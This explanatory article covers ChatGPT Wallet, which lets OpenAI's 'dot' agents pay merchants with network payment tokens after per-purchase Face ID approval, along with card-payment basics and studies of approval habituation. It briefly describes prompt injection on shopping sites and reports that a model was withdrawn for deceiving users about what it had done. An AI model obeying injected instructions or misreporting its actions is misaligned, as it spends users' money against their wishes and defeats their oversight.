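# How ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents pay without seeing card numbers

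## What ChatGPT Wallet is and how card payments work

ChatGPT Wallet is a payment feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant. It lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user, buy things online without access to the user's card number. The agent prepares an order, and the user approves it with a Face ID or fingerprint check. The card network, which carries payment messages between banks, then supplies a substitute card number for the purchase. OpenAI launched the Wallet on November 13, 2026, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

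At launch, the Wallet worked only with dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, and only for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Subscribers had to be 18 or older and hold an eligible US-issued card, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Pro starts at $100 a month, so this was a small share of the 1.2 billion people who, by OpenAI's count, use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the limited launch as deliberate. Shopping sites and fraud checks still have to adapt to recognize purchases by agents, and OpenAI wants to see how that goes before it expands access.

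The Wallet became available to more people within three weeks. On December 2 OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, and Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that US subscribers to either plan could have a dot check out through the Wallet. The rollout seems to be gradual. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reported on December 4 that American Express and OpenAI had begun adding Plus subscribers who hold Amex cards and already have access to dots. Dots are now available in most of the world and on several business plans, but the Wallet is not, so a Plus subscriber in Germany can have a dot but no Wallet for it to pay with.

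OpenAI may intend the Wallet for other agents too. The launch page's short description in search results also mentions two other OpenAI products, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex. The announcement limits the first release to dots, and the December reports describe purchases only through dots.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT Wallet the first wallet that both keeps card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The claim rests on combining the two, since card networks have supplied substitute numbers to phone wallets since 2014 and paying with a fingerprint is about as old. The buyer at the checkout is new, because it is software on a remote computer. The rest of the sale is much like ordinary online shopping. The user buys directly from the merchant, the business that sells the item, which still sets the price, ships the goods and handles returns. *OpenAI wants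 ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now.

### An ordinary online card payment

The Wallet is built on the existing card system, so it helps to know how card payments work without an agent.

Suppose someone buys an $80 lamp online. The buyer types a card number, expiration date and security code into the merchant's checkout page. Many merchants prefer not to handle this data themselves, so they use a payment processor, a company such as Stripe or Adyen that collects card data and sends payment messages for other businesses. The processor sends a request for $80 through the merchant's bank to the card network. The network uses the first digits of the card number to identify the card's issuer and forwards the request there.

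The issuer, which is the bank or company that gave the user the card, decides whether to approve the payment. Its computers check that the account is open, that the expiration date and security code match, and that the user has enough credit or money. They also score the purchase for signs of fraud, such as an unusual amount or a shop in a country where the user has never bought anything. The answer goes back to the merchant along the same route, usually within a second or two.

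Visa and Mastercard run card networks and leave issuing cards to banks, while American Express often does both. Apetrei describes American Express as running its own validation and risk checks on Wallet purchases, which it can do because it is also the issuer. For a Visa card, for example, the user's bank does these checks.

In card payments, "authorization" means the issuer's approval of a charge, not the user's consent. An issuer may decline a purchase that the user approved, or authorize a charge that the user knows nothing about, as in a typical case of card fraud. The distinction matters even more when an agent makes the purchase, because the issuer can't directly see what the user told the agent to buy.

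During authorization, the issuer sets aside $80 of the user's credit but moves no money, and the purchase appears on the account as pending. The merchant later confirms the final amount, often when the lamp ships. In settlement, the issuer pays the merchant's bank through the network, and the companies along the way keep their fees. This commonly takes a day or more after the merchant confirms the charge. The delay lets the merchant cancel before any money moves if the lamp is out of stock. It also means the card number used at checkout must still identify the right account days later, and again if the user returns the lamp.

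### Why a card number is worth stealing

The card number identifies the account. It normally has 16 digits on Visa and Mastercard cards and 15 on American Express cards. The first digits identify the network and the issuer, most of the others identify the individual account, and the last is a check digit, calculated from the rest, that catches most typing mistakes. The number is hard to keep secret because it traditionally appears on the card and every shop where the user pays may receive it.

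The expiration date shows that the card is current. It also makes guessing card numbers slightly harder, since a thief must guess the matching date too. The security code, three digits on most cards and four on American Express, suggests that the buyer has the card at hand. Card industry rules forbid merchants to keep the code once the issuer has authorized a payment, so a criminal who copies a shop's customer database should not get it. The rule doesn't protect against software planted on the checkout page, which captures everything the user types, including the code.

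These data don't specify an amount, a shop or a date of sale. Someone with the details used to buy an $80 lamp in one shop can often use them to buy a $900 phone in another, until the issuer notices something odd or the user cancels the card. Some issuers and shops ask for a further check, such as a code sent by text message, but many US purchases go through without one. Stopping fraud then depends largely on the issuer's fraud scoring, which works on probabilities and can both block legitimate purchases and approve fraudulent ones.

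### The payment token

A payment token is a substitute card number that the card network links to the real card. In ChatGPT Wallet, the token comes with its own security code and expiration date, so it works in an ordinary checkout form. The merchant charges the token, the network finds the real card behind it, and the issuer authorizes the payment much as it would any other. Someone who steals the token does not learn the real card number, and the network can cancel or restrict the token while the real card keeps working. Apple Pay works similarly. When a user adds a card, the iPhone stores a substitute number, and at the till it sends that number with a code that is good for one payment. TechRadar's *OpenAI signs major Visa deal*, on an agreement that OpenAI and Visa announced in June 2026, made the same comparison. Both services replace the card number, but an Apple Pay user is normally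 the person doing the shopping, while a Wallet user may see the order only after an agent has put it together.

### What a dot is

OpenAI introduced dots on September 29, 2026, at Dev Day, its conference for developers. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, each dot runs on the company's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own cloud computer. This is a machine in a data center that the dot operates over the internet, so it can keep working when the user's phone is off.

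Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for the next question, a dot can hold a standing assignment. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user agrees, starts a refund request. Before the Wallet existed, the journalist Casey Newton had a dot help fill out a form for an insurance broker. It found his lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

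A dot shops by opening the merchant's site in a browser on its cloud computer and using the same pages as a human customer. Agents of this kind generally work in a loop. Software gives the model the current page, as a picture or text, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a form. The software carries out the action and gives the model the resulting page. A single purchase may take dozens of rounds to search, compare products, choose a size, add the item to the cart and enter an address. Keverenge reports that, with the user's permission, a dot can also sign in to the user's accounts on websites, using logins saved in 1Password, a password manager, or in ChatGPT's own equivalent.

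Because of this loop, it would be unwise to paste a card number into the chat and tell the agent to go shopping. The number would become part of the text the model works from, and the model could then type it into any form on any site the task led it to. Some of those sites might be fake. Even on a real site, the model has to read text written by strangers, who may have planted instructions to make an agent obey them instead of the user. This technique is known as prompt injection. A human shopper can fall for a fake store too, but a dot may visit many more sites in a day than its user would, and may do so while the user is asleep.

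The agent can also go wrong without being attacked. The day before it introduced dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Newsroom America reports that company executives made an effort to reassure users that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what its users and makers intend. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI is judging its own model, and a payment system should not have to depend on that judgment.

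When Visa and OpenAI announced their agreement in June, Fortune (2026) listed other risks that worried banks: the customer might overspend, the agent might buy the wrong item, or the customer might claim never to have authorized the purchase. Hiding the card number behind a payment token doesn't address any of these risks. The Wallet addresses them with the approval, the user's consent to one particular purchase, which also leaves a record of what the user agreed to. Because the token and the approval do separate jobs, a weakness in one is not necessarily a weakness in the other.

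For now every purchase needs an approval, although OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents buy alone within limits set in advance.

### A purchase in five steps

1. The user adds a card to the Wallet. This happens once, and later purchases do not require the card details again.
2. The user asks a dot for something. The dot looks for it, fills a cart on the merchant's website and prepares the order.
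3. The Wallet shows the user the items, the total and the selected card. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan.
4. The card network issues a payment token, and the dot pays with it on the merchant's website.
5. The merchant charges the token, the network connects the charge to the real card, and the issuer authorizes or declines it. Settlement follows later, as do any refund or dispute.

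## Choosing a way for an agent to pay, and adding a card

The table compares five ways an agent can pay for a cart. The issuer and the card network know the real card number in every case, so the second column lists who else holds it.

| Method | Who else holds the real card number | What the merchant must build | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user takes over and types the card | The merchant or its payment processor | Nothing | Purchases at any shop until the issuer blocks the card |
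| The agent uses a saved card | The shop, its payment processor or the browser | Nothing | Orders at one shop if a thief gets into the account; purchases anywhere if the number itself leaks |
| The agent uses a virtual card with a limit | The company that supplies the virtual card | Nothing | Whatever remains of the limit |
| The agent passes a token to the merchant's systems | The payment processor that issues the token | A connection that accepts orders from agents | At most the cart total, at one merchant |
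| The agent types in the Wallet's payment token | The payment processor that receives the card details at sign-up | Nothing new at checkout, though firewalls and fraud filters may need changes | Depends on the limits the network sets for the token |

If the user types in the card number, the shop needs no new technology. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, stopped at the payment page so that the user could take over the browser. The software must stop recording the screen while the user types, or the model may see the number. The user also has to be available then, which is inconvenient if the agent shops overnight.

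A card saved in a shop account avoids the wait. Shops usually display only the last four digits, so the agent can place the order without seeing the full number. But if nobody has to confirm the order, an agent misled by a malicious page could buy anything the shop sells and send it to a new address. Cards saved in a browser carry a further risk, because autofill writes the full number into the page, where the agent may be able to read it. Dots can sign in to websites with saved logins, so a dot may be able to use a card saved at a shop even if the user has never set up the Wallet.

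Some banks and card services offer virtual cards, which are extra card numbers with a spending limit or a restriction to one shop. A user who gives an agent a virtual card with a $100 limit knows they can lose about $100 at most. But the agent sees this number and could type it into a fake shop. The limit also doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong lamp for $95. If the user sets the limit too close to the price, sales tax or shipping may push the total over it, and the payment will fail.

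The last two methods both replace the card number with a token. One, which OpenAI tried a year before it launched the Wallet, needs merchants to build a connection for agents. The other uses the checkout page that merchants already have.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on September 29, 2025, with the payment processor Stripe. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how a user who asked for running shoes could tap "Buy" next to a product and confirm the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat. Subscribers could pay with the card they had on file with OpenAI. The feature was open to US users of the free, Plus and Pro plans, who could buy single items from US sellers on the marketplace Etsy. OpenAI said that more than a million merchants who run their online shops on Shopify would follow soon.

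ChatGPT sent these orders directly to the merchant's computer systems instead of placing them on the merchant's website. It used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI and Stripe developed for messages between agents and shops. The merchant could accept or decline the order. If it accepted, it charged the buyer and shipped the goods as usual.

To pay, ChatGPT sent the merchant a Shared Payment Token, which Stripe issued after the buyer chose a payment method. The token let ChatGPT start the payment without exposing the card details. Each token worked only for a specific merchant and cart total, so someone who stole the token for an $80 lamp could at most pay the same shop $80. Unlike the Wallet's payment token, it was not a substitute card number, so nobody could type it into an ordinary checkout form. The merchant's systems had to be set up to accept it.

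OpenAI played down the work this involved, saying that a merchant already using Stripe could turn on agent payments with as little as one line of code and that others could join without changing their payment processor. But besides setting up payments, a shop has to keep the stock and price information in ChatGPT up to date. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* calls inventory management "disastrously absent" from the plan. Chatbots showed items that were out of stock or that the merchant had never meant to sell there.

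Merchants paid OpenAI what it called a "small fee" on each completed purchase, but the launch post gives no percentage. The post says products with Instant Checkout got no preference in search results, yet it also lists Instant Checkout among the factors ChatGPT considered when several merchants sold the same product. A merchant could reasonably have concluded that joining would help its ranking.

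Instant Checkout lasted just over five months. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to March 4, 2026. OpenAI explained the change in a blog post on March 24, and MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) reports that the company said it was "deprioritizing" Instant Checkout as a standalone offering.

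The usual figure of about 30 participating merchants comes from Shopify, which told Forrester about a month before the withdrawal that the number was "closer to 30 and climbing". The news site The Information put it at a dozen. According to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*, Shopify's president told investors on March 3 that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind. That count should have been the larger one because it covered more than ChatGPT, so Shopify's two figures conflict. Both are far below the million merchants OpenAI had promised.

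Both counts also leave out Etsy. An Etsy spokesperson confirmed that millions of its items were available through Instant Checkout, but Etsy did not see a large volume of sales, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). A shortage of merchants can't fully explain the failure if sales were low even where items were available. The Information's source also said that people used ChatGPT to research products and then didn't buy them there.

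Walmart had a similar experience. Daniel Danker, one of its executives, said shoppers were three times less likely to buy products sold inside the chat than products that sent them to Walmart's site. The two groups of products may have differed in other ways, so the checkout may not explain the whole gap. Danker's explanation is still plausible. He said customers feared that buying items one at a time would bring them five boxes, and that they often already had other things in their Walmart cart.

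OpenAI's explanation was that, for merchants, the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". Retailers had complained about this. An executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the feature needed coupons, loyalty programs, live stock levels and store pickup, among other things, and the outlet concludes that it never got them. Retailers also wanted to show customers other products, which is hard when a chatbot handles the sale. OpenAI's explanation seems true, but it leaves out the poor sales.

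After the withdrawal, checkout moved back to the merchants. Walmart opened an app inside ChatGPT where customers could link their accounts and use Walmart's own payment system. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reports that Shopify told its merchants buyers would "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". In practice, the buyer paid in the merchant's online store, which opened in a browser within the ChatGPT app, according to a statement by Shopify vice president Mani Fazeli that OpenAI published. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says the protocol is still in use, powering the new product listings.

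The Wallet avoids many of the problems that retailers complained about. A dot shops on the merchant's own site, which already has the full cart, coupons and loyalty program, and OpenAI does not have to sign up merchants one by one. Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, a Korean-language guide to the Wallet, notes that neither the launch announcement nor OpenAI's guide for merchants mentions the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The drawback is that a dot at an ordinary checkout can look like a malicious bot, whereas with Instant Checkout the merchant knew that an order came from ChatGPT. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, therefore warns that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting, even though the tokens work with existing checkouts.

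Low demand may still be a problem for the Wallet. In a March 2026 Forrester survey, adults in the US, UK and Canada who regularly used AI chat tools said they used them least for completing purchases. However, Instant Checkout mostly saved a few clicks for people who were already shopping. A dot can also do the shopping, so people who had no use for a "Buy" button might still want a dot.

### Is it the first wallet of its kind?

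OpenAI bases its "first wallet" claim on combining hidden card details with a security check for every purchase. Several earlier products came close.

Instant Checkout hid the card details and asked the user to confirm each order. Tapping a button is a weaker check than Face ID because anyone holding the unlocked phone can do it. Visa and Mastercard announced programs in April 2025 that supply agents with tokens, but these are services for companies that build agents, and shoppers can't sign up for them as wallets.

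Google is a closer rival. In September 2025 it published the Agent Payments Protocol, which keeps card details away from the shopping agent and can record the user's consent with a digital signature. The protocol is a standard rather than a wallet, and it doesn't require a check for every purchase because it also allows purchases when the user is absent. Two months later Google announced a feature that buys a product on the merchant's site with Google Pay once the user has confirmed the purchase and shipping details. This is very similar to the Wallet, and the remaining difference would be whether the user must always pass a security check or can just press a button.

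PayPal agreed in October 2025 to put its digital wallet into ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025). A PayPal guide also describes checkout inside the AI search service Perplexity. Merchants that accept PayPal don't receive the buyer's card number. But PayPal lets customers stay logged in on a device, so it doesn't always verify the buyer again before a payment.

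The best candidate for a counterexample to OpenAI's claim may be Alipay, the payment service affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to Forrester, Alipay has its own protocol for agent payments and supports shopping in Alibaba's AI app, Qwen. Alipay is a wallet, and its users are used to paying with a fingerprint, face scan or password. If it required one of these for every purchase in Qwen before November 2026, OpenAI's claim is wrong.

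None of the others clearly disproves the claim, but it is narrow. The only part OpenAI can plausibly call new is that the security check is compulsory, and it expects to relax that rule in time.

### Adding a card

A user can add a card by asking the dot, for example with "Help me add a card to Wallet", or through the Wallet menu in ChatGPT's settings. Either way, the user enters the card number, expiration date and security code in a separate secure form. Park, drawing on OpenAI's help article and the Wallet's privacy notice, reports that these details go to a payment processor. OpenAI gets a token that stands for the card, along with limited details such as the last four digits, but not the full number or the security code.

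Online shops commonly use the same arrangement. The payment processor supplies the form, which appears as part of the shop's page, but the user's browser sends the card details directly to the processor. The last four digits, which are not enough to pay with, let the Wallet display a label such as "Visa ending in 4821" so that the user can tell one card from another.

The issuer may then check that the person adding the card is its customer. It can ask for a verification code, usually sent by text message or email, or for approval in the bank's app. Chase cardholders must approve the connection in the Chase mobile app.

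This step guards against a kind of fraud that later security checks would miss. Suppose a thief buys stolen card details and adds them to their own Wallet. Every purchase would then pass the Face ID check, which confirms that the buyer owns the phone but not that they own the card. Something similar happened in early 2015, soon after Apple Pay launched. Criminals added stolen cards to iPhones, and some banks asked for little more than personal details that the criminals could also buy.

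A verification code makes this harder, though thieves regularly trick people into reading codes over the phone or typing them into fake websites. Approval in the bank's app leaves no code to steal, but a caller posing as the bank can still persuade the customer to tap "approve". Anyone who receives a request to connect a card to ChatGPT without having started one should refuse it and contact the issuer.

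### Which cards the Wallet accepts

According to Park, the Wallet accepts US-issued credit cards from American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Chase is a bank, and its credit cards run on the Visa or Mastercard networks. OpenAI may list it separately because of the extra step in the Chase app.

Apetrei says an American Express card qualifies only if it is a US consumer or small-business card issued by American Express itself. A card with the American Express logo from another bank would therefore not qualify, and it seems a large company's corporate card would not either.

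The Wallet doesn't accept debit cards or virtual cards. Park reports no reason for either rule, but the rule against debit cards is probably meant to limit the harm to users if something goes wrong while the product is new. A fraudulent debit payment takes money out of the user's bank account, which can leave too little for rent while the bank investigates. With a credit card, the user can contest the charge before paying the bill, and US law generally gives credit card users stronger protection.

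The problem with virtual cards is more technical. They already stand in for another account, so the network would be issuing a substitute for a substitute. Some also expire after one purchase, which could cause trouble if the merchant charges the card in two parts or sends a refund weeks later.

These rules prevent a user from putting a $100 virtual card in the Wallet as an extra safeguard in case the security check fails or the user approves a purchase carelessly. They also exclude people who have only a debit card, including many younger adults. Those people would have to take over at the checkout and type in the card details themselves, on sites where the dot allows it.

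### Mistakes to avoid, and removing a card

OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* forbids users from entering card numbers, security codes or PINs into conversations. Users could easily break this rule by mistake when giving the dot their card details, because they can start adding a card by asking for help in the chat. The rule also covers files, including a photo of the card or a PDF that shows the full number. OpenAI makes users solely responsible for keeping such data out.

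Someone who has already sent an agent a card number in a message should delete the message. That may not be enough, because the agent may already have used the number or copied it into its notes, so it is safer to ask the issuer for a new card number as well.

A fake form is harder to spot. A web page or message that the dot reads could link to an imitation of the Wallet's card form. Opening the Wallet menu in settings is safer than following a link, even one in the chat. Adding a card also shouldn't require its PIN or the password to the user's bank account.

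Before adding a card, it helps to check that the bank has the user's current phone number and email address, because the verification code may otherwise go to an old one. Someone with several cards may want to add one with a low credit limit, which limits how much an unexpected purchase can cost, or one that sends an alert for every charge, which makes such a purchase easier to notice.

The user can remove a card from the same Wallet menu. This doesn't close the card account or cancel an order the merchant has already accepted, and the user has to cancel any subscription separately with the merchant. If someone else may have control of the user's ChatGPT account or phone, the user should also call the issuer, which can block payment tokens linked to the card even if the user can no longer open the Wallet.

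## Reviewing and approving each purchase

Once a card is in the Wallet, the user can ask a dot to shop for a lamp, but the dot must wait for approval before paying. OpenAI makes no exception for small purchases, so a $4 cable needs the same security check as a $900 phone.

### The review screen

The dot sends an approval request, which opens a review screen. According to Park, the screen shows the merchant, the items, the total, the selected card, the delivery details and the terms of any recurring payment. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users choose which card to pay with. The user then presses Approve and passes Face ID, Touch ID or a similar check. The card network issues the payment token only after that, as Pogorelec describes, so if the user refuses or ignores the request, there is no token to steal. The usual drawback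 of waiting is that the item may sell out.

Each line on the screen can reveal a different mistake.

| Line on the screen | What to compare it with | A mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The shop the user had in mind, including the spelling | A lookalike shop |
| Items | The original request, including size and quantity | Three lamps instead of one |
| Total | The price in the chat, plus tax and shipping | Express shipping or insurance that nobody asked for |
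| Card | The card the user wants to charge | A business expense on a personal card |
| Delivery details | The recipient's address and the date they need the item | A gift on its way to the buyer's own home |
| Recurring terms | What the user agreed to buy | A free trial that turns into a monthly charge |

Park's list leaves out some things that matter to a buyer, such as the return policy and whether the item is used. The user has to check the merchant's site for these before approving.

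Users whose devices don't support the check get a link or QR code and approve the purchase on a phone signed in to the same ChatGPT account. A scammer could imitate such a link, but users never retype their card details to approve a purchase, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) notes. A page that asks for them at this stage is probably fake.

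The review screen shows a summary of the merchant's page in ChatGPT, whereas an ordinary checkout shows the page itself. OpenAI does not appear to have explained how the details get from the page to the summary. If the dot copies them, any mistake it makes in reading the page could also appear on the review screen. Comparing the screen with the dot's earlier messages would not reveal the mistake, because both would contain it. An attacker could try to exploit this by misleading the dot. For an expensive item, it is safer to open the product page separately.

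### The order in OpenAI's demonstration

OpenAI's launch post includes a 45-second video of a purchase. As Park describes it, the user asks a dot named Rufus for a gift, with a budget of about $100. The dot suggests a herb gift set that costs $59.97 before tax. After the user agrees, the dot sends an approval request for $66.30 and completes the order once the user approves it.

When the dot suggests something, the user should compare it with the request, checking whether the recipient would like herbs and whether the user wanted to spend closer to $100. Saying "yes" in the chat doesn't approve the purchase or trigger a payment.

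When the approval request arrives, the user should compare the new total with the old price of $59.97. The total is $6.33 higher, or about 10.6 percent. A few US cities have sales tax that high, so the difference could be tax alone, but in most of the country it would have to include something else, such as shipping. The user should also check the quantity, since $59.97 could be the price of one set or of three items at $19.99 each.

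The review screen in the video shows the amount, the item, the delivery date and a Visa card. For a gift, the date and address may matter more than the $6.33 amount. For example, a herb set that arrives two days after the birthday is too late, even if the price is right.

After paying, the dot warns that the last four digits on the receipt may differ from those on the user's card, because the merchant received a substitute number. The user should match the receipt to the approval by merchant, items and total. The card statement should also show a charge of $66.30.

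The budget in this example is only an instruction to the dot. Nothing in the published description suggests that the Wallet would have blocked a $140 request, so the user enforces the budget by reading the total. The video shows an easy case, with one product going to one address. A grocery order might have 40 items, several of them substitutions, and few people would check every line on a phone.

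### How the security check works

When someone sets up Face ID or a fingerprint reader, the device stores a mathematical description of the face or finger in a protected part of its hardware. It then compares each new scan with that description. On an iPhone, apps receive the result of the comparison but never the scan itself. According to Park, the Wallet's terms likewise state that OpenAI gets no raw face or fingerprint data when the check runs on the device.

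OpenAI's servers still need to know that the check succeeded. If the app simply sent them the word "yes", malicious software could send the same word. Passkeys, which many websites now offer in place of passwords, solve this problem with cryptography. The public standard behind them is Web Authentication, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. It works as follows:

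1. During setup, the user's device creates two linked keys. The private key stays secret, and the service receives the public key.
2. For each check, the service sends a challenge, which is a new random number.
3. The device scans the user's face or finger. If the scan matches, the device allows the private key to be used.
4. The device uses that key to sign a response containing the challenge, the identity of the website and a statement that the device verified the user.
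5. The service checks the signature with the public key.

Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check one. A thief who records a response can't reuse it, because the next check has a different challenge. A response created for a fake website also fails on the real one, because the signed data identifies the fake site.

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that the Wallet uses passkeys. The details it has disclosed are consistent with either passkeys or an app with its own key that Face ID unlocks. The QR code is also inconclusive. Passkeys have their own QR method, but it uses Bluetooth to confirm that the phone is near the computer, whereas Park mentions only a phone signed in to the same account.

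A passkey signature covers a random challenge but doesn't automatically cover the order, so the service has to keep track of which purchase the challenge belongs to. With Secure Payment Confirmation, another W3C specification, the browser displays the payee, the amount and the card, and the device signs those details along with the challenge. If anyone later changed the amount in the record, the signature would no longer match. It isn't clear whether the Wallet signs order details in this way.

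### What the check proves

A successful check is good evidence that a person the device recognizes was present and confirmed the purchase. Apple says a random stranger has less than a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone with Face ID, and a one in 50,000 chance with Touch ID when one fingerprint is stored.

Relatives are a more realistic concern than strangers. An iPhone with Touch ID can store up to five fingerprints, and one of them may belong to a partner or child. The passkey standard also lets a device accept a PIN or passcode instead of a scan, and the service can't necessarily detect which one the person used. If the Wallet accepts a passcode, someone who has watched the user type it could approve purchases on the user's phone. Before adding a card, users can reduce these risks by deleting other people's fingerprints from the phone and changing a passcode that others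 know.

The Face ID check doesn't verify the product or the seller, so a user deceived by a fake shop will still pass it. It also doesn't show that the user read the screen, since a glance is enough to unlock a phone.

### What an approval covers

OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists separate terms of use for the Wallet. According to Park, an approval under these terms covers only the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details shown on the screen. If something material changes before payment, the user must approve the purchase again.

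If the shop in the demonstration runs out of the herb set and offers a similar one with different plants, the dot should come back for a new approval because the item has changed. It should do the same if shipping raises the total from $66.30 to $76.30. Park's summary doesn't define "material", so it is hard to predict whether a smaller change would bring a second request. For example, the tax may rise by two cents when the shop processes the full address, or delivery may slip by a day.

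EU rules are stricter about price than the Wallet's terms, though they don't apply to the Wallet, which is US-only. Since 2019, EU law has generally required banks to link a customer's authentication of an online payment to a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the authentication. The Wallet's terms cover more details, including the items and the address, but leave room for judgment about which changes matter.

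The terms are also only a promise, and to keep it, OpenAI's software has to detect that the merchant's page no longer matches the approved order, possibly seconds before the dot pays. A limit on the token itself would add protection, since the card network could refuse a larger charge even if the software missed the change.

Subscriptions need particular care because a user who approves a monthly plan has probably agreed to the renewals too. The user may not get to review each renewal charge, so the recurring terms may be the only warning before the merchant starts charging the card each month.

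Constantin reports that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. This is useful because the dot's summary of a purchase may be wrong. If the summary lists one lamp and three arrive, the record should show how many the user approved. But it can't show what the user meant to buy, and it will repeat any error on the review screen. It's also unclear how much the record would count in a dispute with the issuer. For an expensive order, the user can take a screenshot of the review screen to have a copy that doesn't depend on access to ChatGPT.

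### Do people read what they approve?

There does not seem to be any published research yet on how carefully Wallet users read the review screen. The closest evidence comes from online banking, software warnings and AI coding agents, and most of it is discouraging.

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems* (AlZomai and colleagues, 2008) tested a task much like checking a Wallet order. Participants used a simulated online bank, which texted them the recipient's account number and a code to confirm each transfer. In some transfers, the researchers changed the account number to imitate an attack. Participants confirmed 21 percent of the transfers with obvious changes and 61 percent of those with subtle ones. Account numbers are harder to compare than product names, so Wallet users may be better at spotting the wrong item, but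 they could still miss a small change in the total.

People may also approve a purchase without looking at the review screen. *Android Permissions* (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. At the time, users saw a list of the data and functions an app could use before they installed the app. Only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list during installation, and 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about its meaning. A review screen is easier to understand than a list of technical permissions, but people can skip reading either one.

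Repetition makes this worse through habituation, a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo et al., 2014) tested this by having participants respond repeatedly to the same pop-up window and then changing the text in one of its fields. With more repetition beforehand, the share of participants who responded to the change fell to about a third of its earlier level. The Wallet is uncomfortably similar, because its layout stays the same and the important information is in a few changing fields. In the study, more people noticed the change when they had to wait before closing the window.

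People can begin to tune out a repeated warning almost immediately. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) scanned the brains of 25 people as they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by some of the same researchers, followed people over a working week and found that their attention partly recovered overnight.

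Evidence from AI agents supports the same conclusion, though it is harder to interpret. Claude Code, a coding agent made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, asks for permission before certain actions. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93 percent of these requests. They weren't necessarily careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. But in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have replaced some of the prompts with another kind of supervision.

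### The case for checking every purchase

People do respond to some warnings, so these results don't make the approval pointless. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Firefox users ignored only 7.2 percent of warnings about malicious software. But Chrome users clicked through 70.2 percent of warnings about a site's security certificate, many of which were false alarms. The Wallet's screen has an advantage over browser warnings because it always concerns the user's own money, and the user has usually just asked for the item.

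Purchase approvals should also be less frequent than a coding agent's permission requests, which may come dozens of times in an afternoon, because most people buy things online only a few times a week. If attention partly recovers overnight, people should habituate less to an approval every few days than to the rapid repetition in the experiments.

A required check can also stop a purchase that the user never requested. Someone who gets an approval request for a $900 phone while cooking dinner can tell that something is wrong without reading it closely. This protection can fail if the requests keep coming. In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password sent repeated login requests until the contractor accepted one. A user who keeps getting requests for a purchase they didn't ask for should decline them all and stop the dot's task.

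Some evidence suggests that payment checks reduce fraud. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *Report on Payment Fraud* (2024) found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the EU's rules on customer checks may not apply. International payments are also riskier for other reasons, so the checks can't explain the whole difference.

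For now, checking every purchase seems right. It takes the user a few seconds, while an unwanted order can mean a return, a refund request and a long wait. That tradeoff could change if dots start buying printer ink and paper towels every week. EU rules already let banks skip the check for many online payments of up to €30, and OpenAI plans to let users approve some purchases in advance. Until then, the Wallet could make the screen harder to ignore by highlighting whatever differs from the user's request, or by adding a short delay when the total is unusually high.

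## How the card network issues the token and charges the card

After the user approves an order, the card network issues a payment token, the dot enters it at the merchant's checkout, and the issuer decides whether to authorize the charge. Specialists call the use of such tokens network tokenization.

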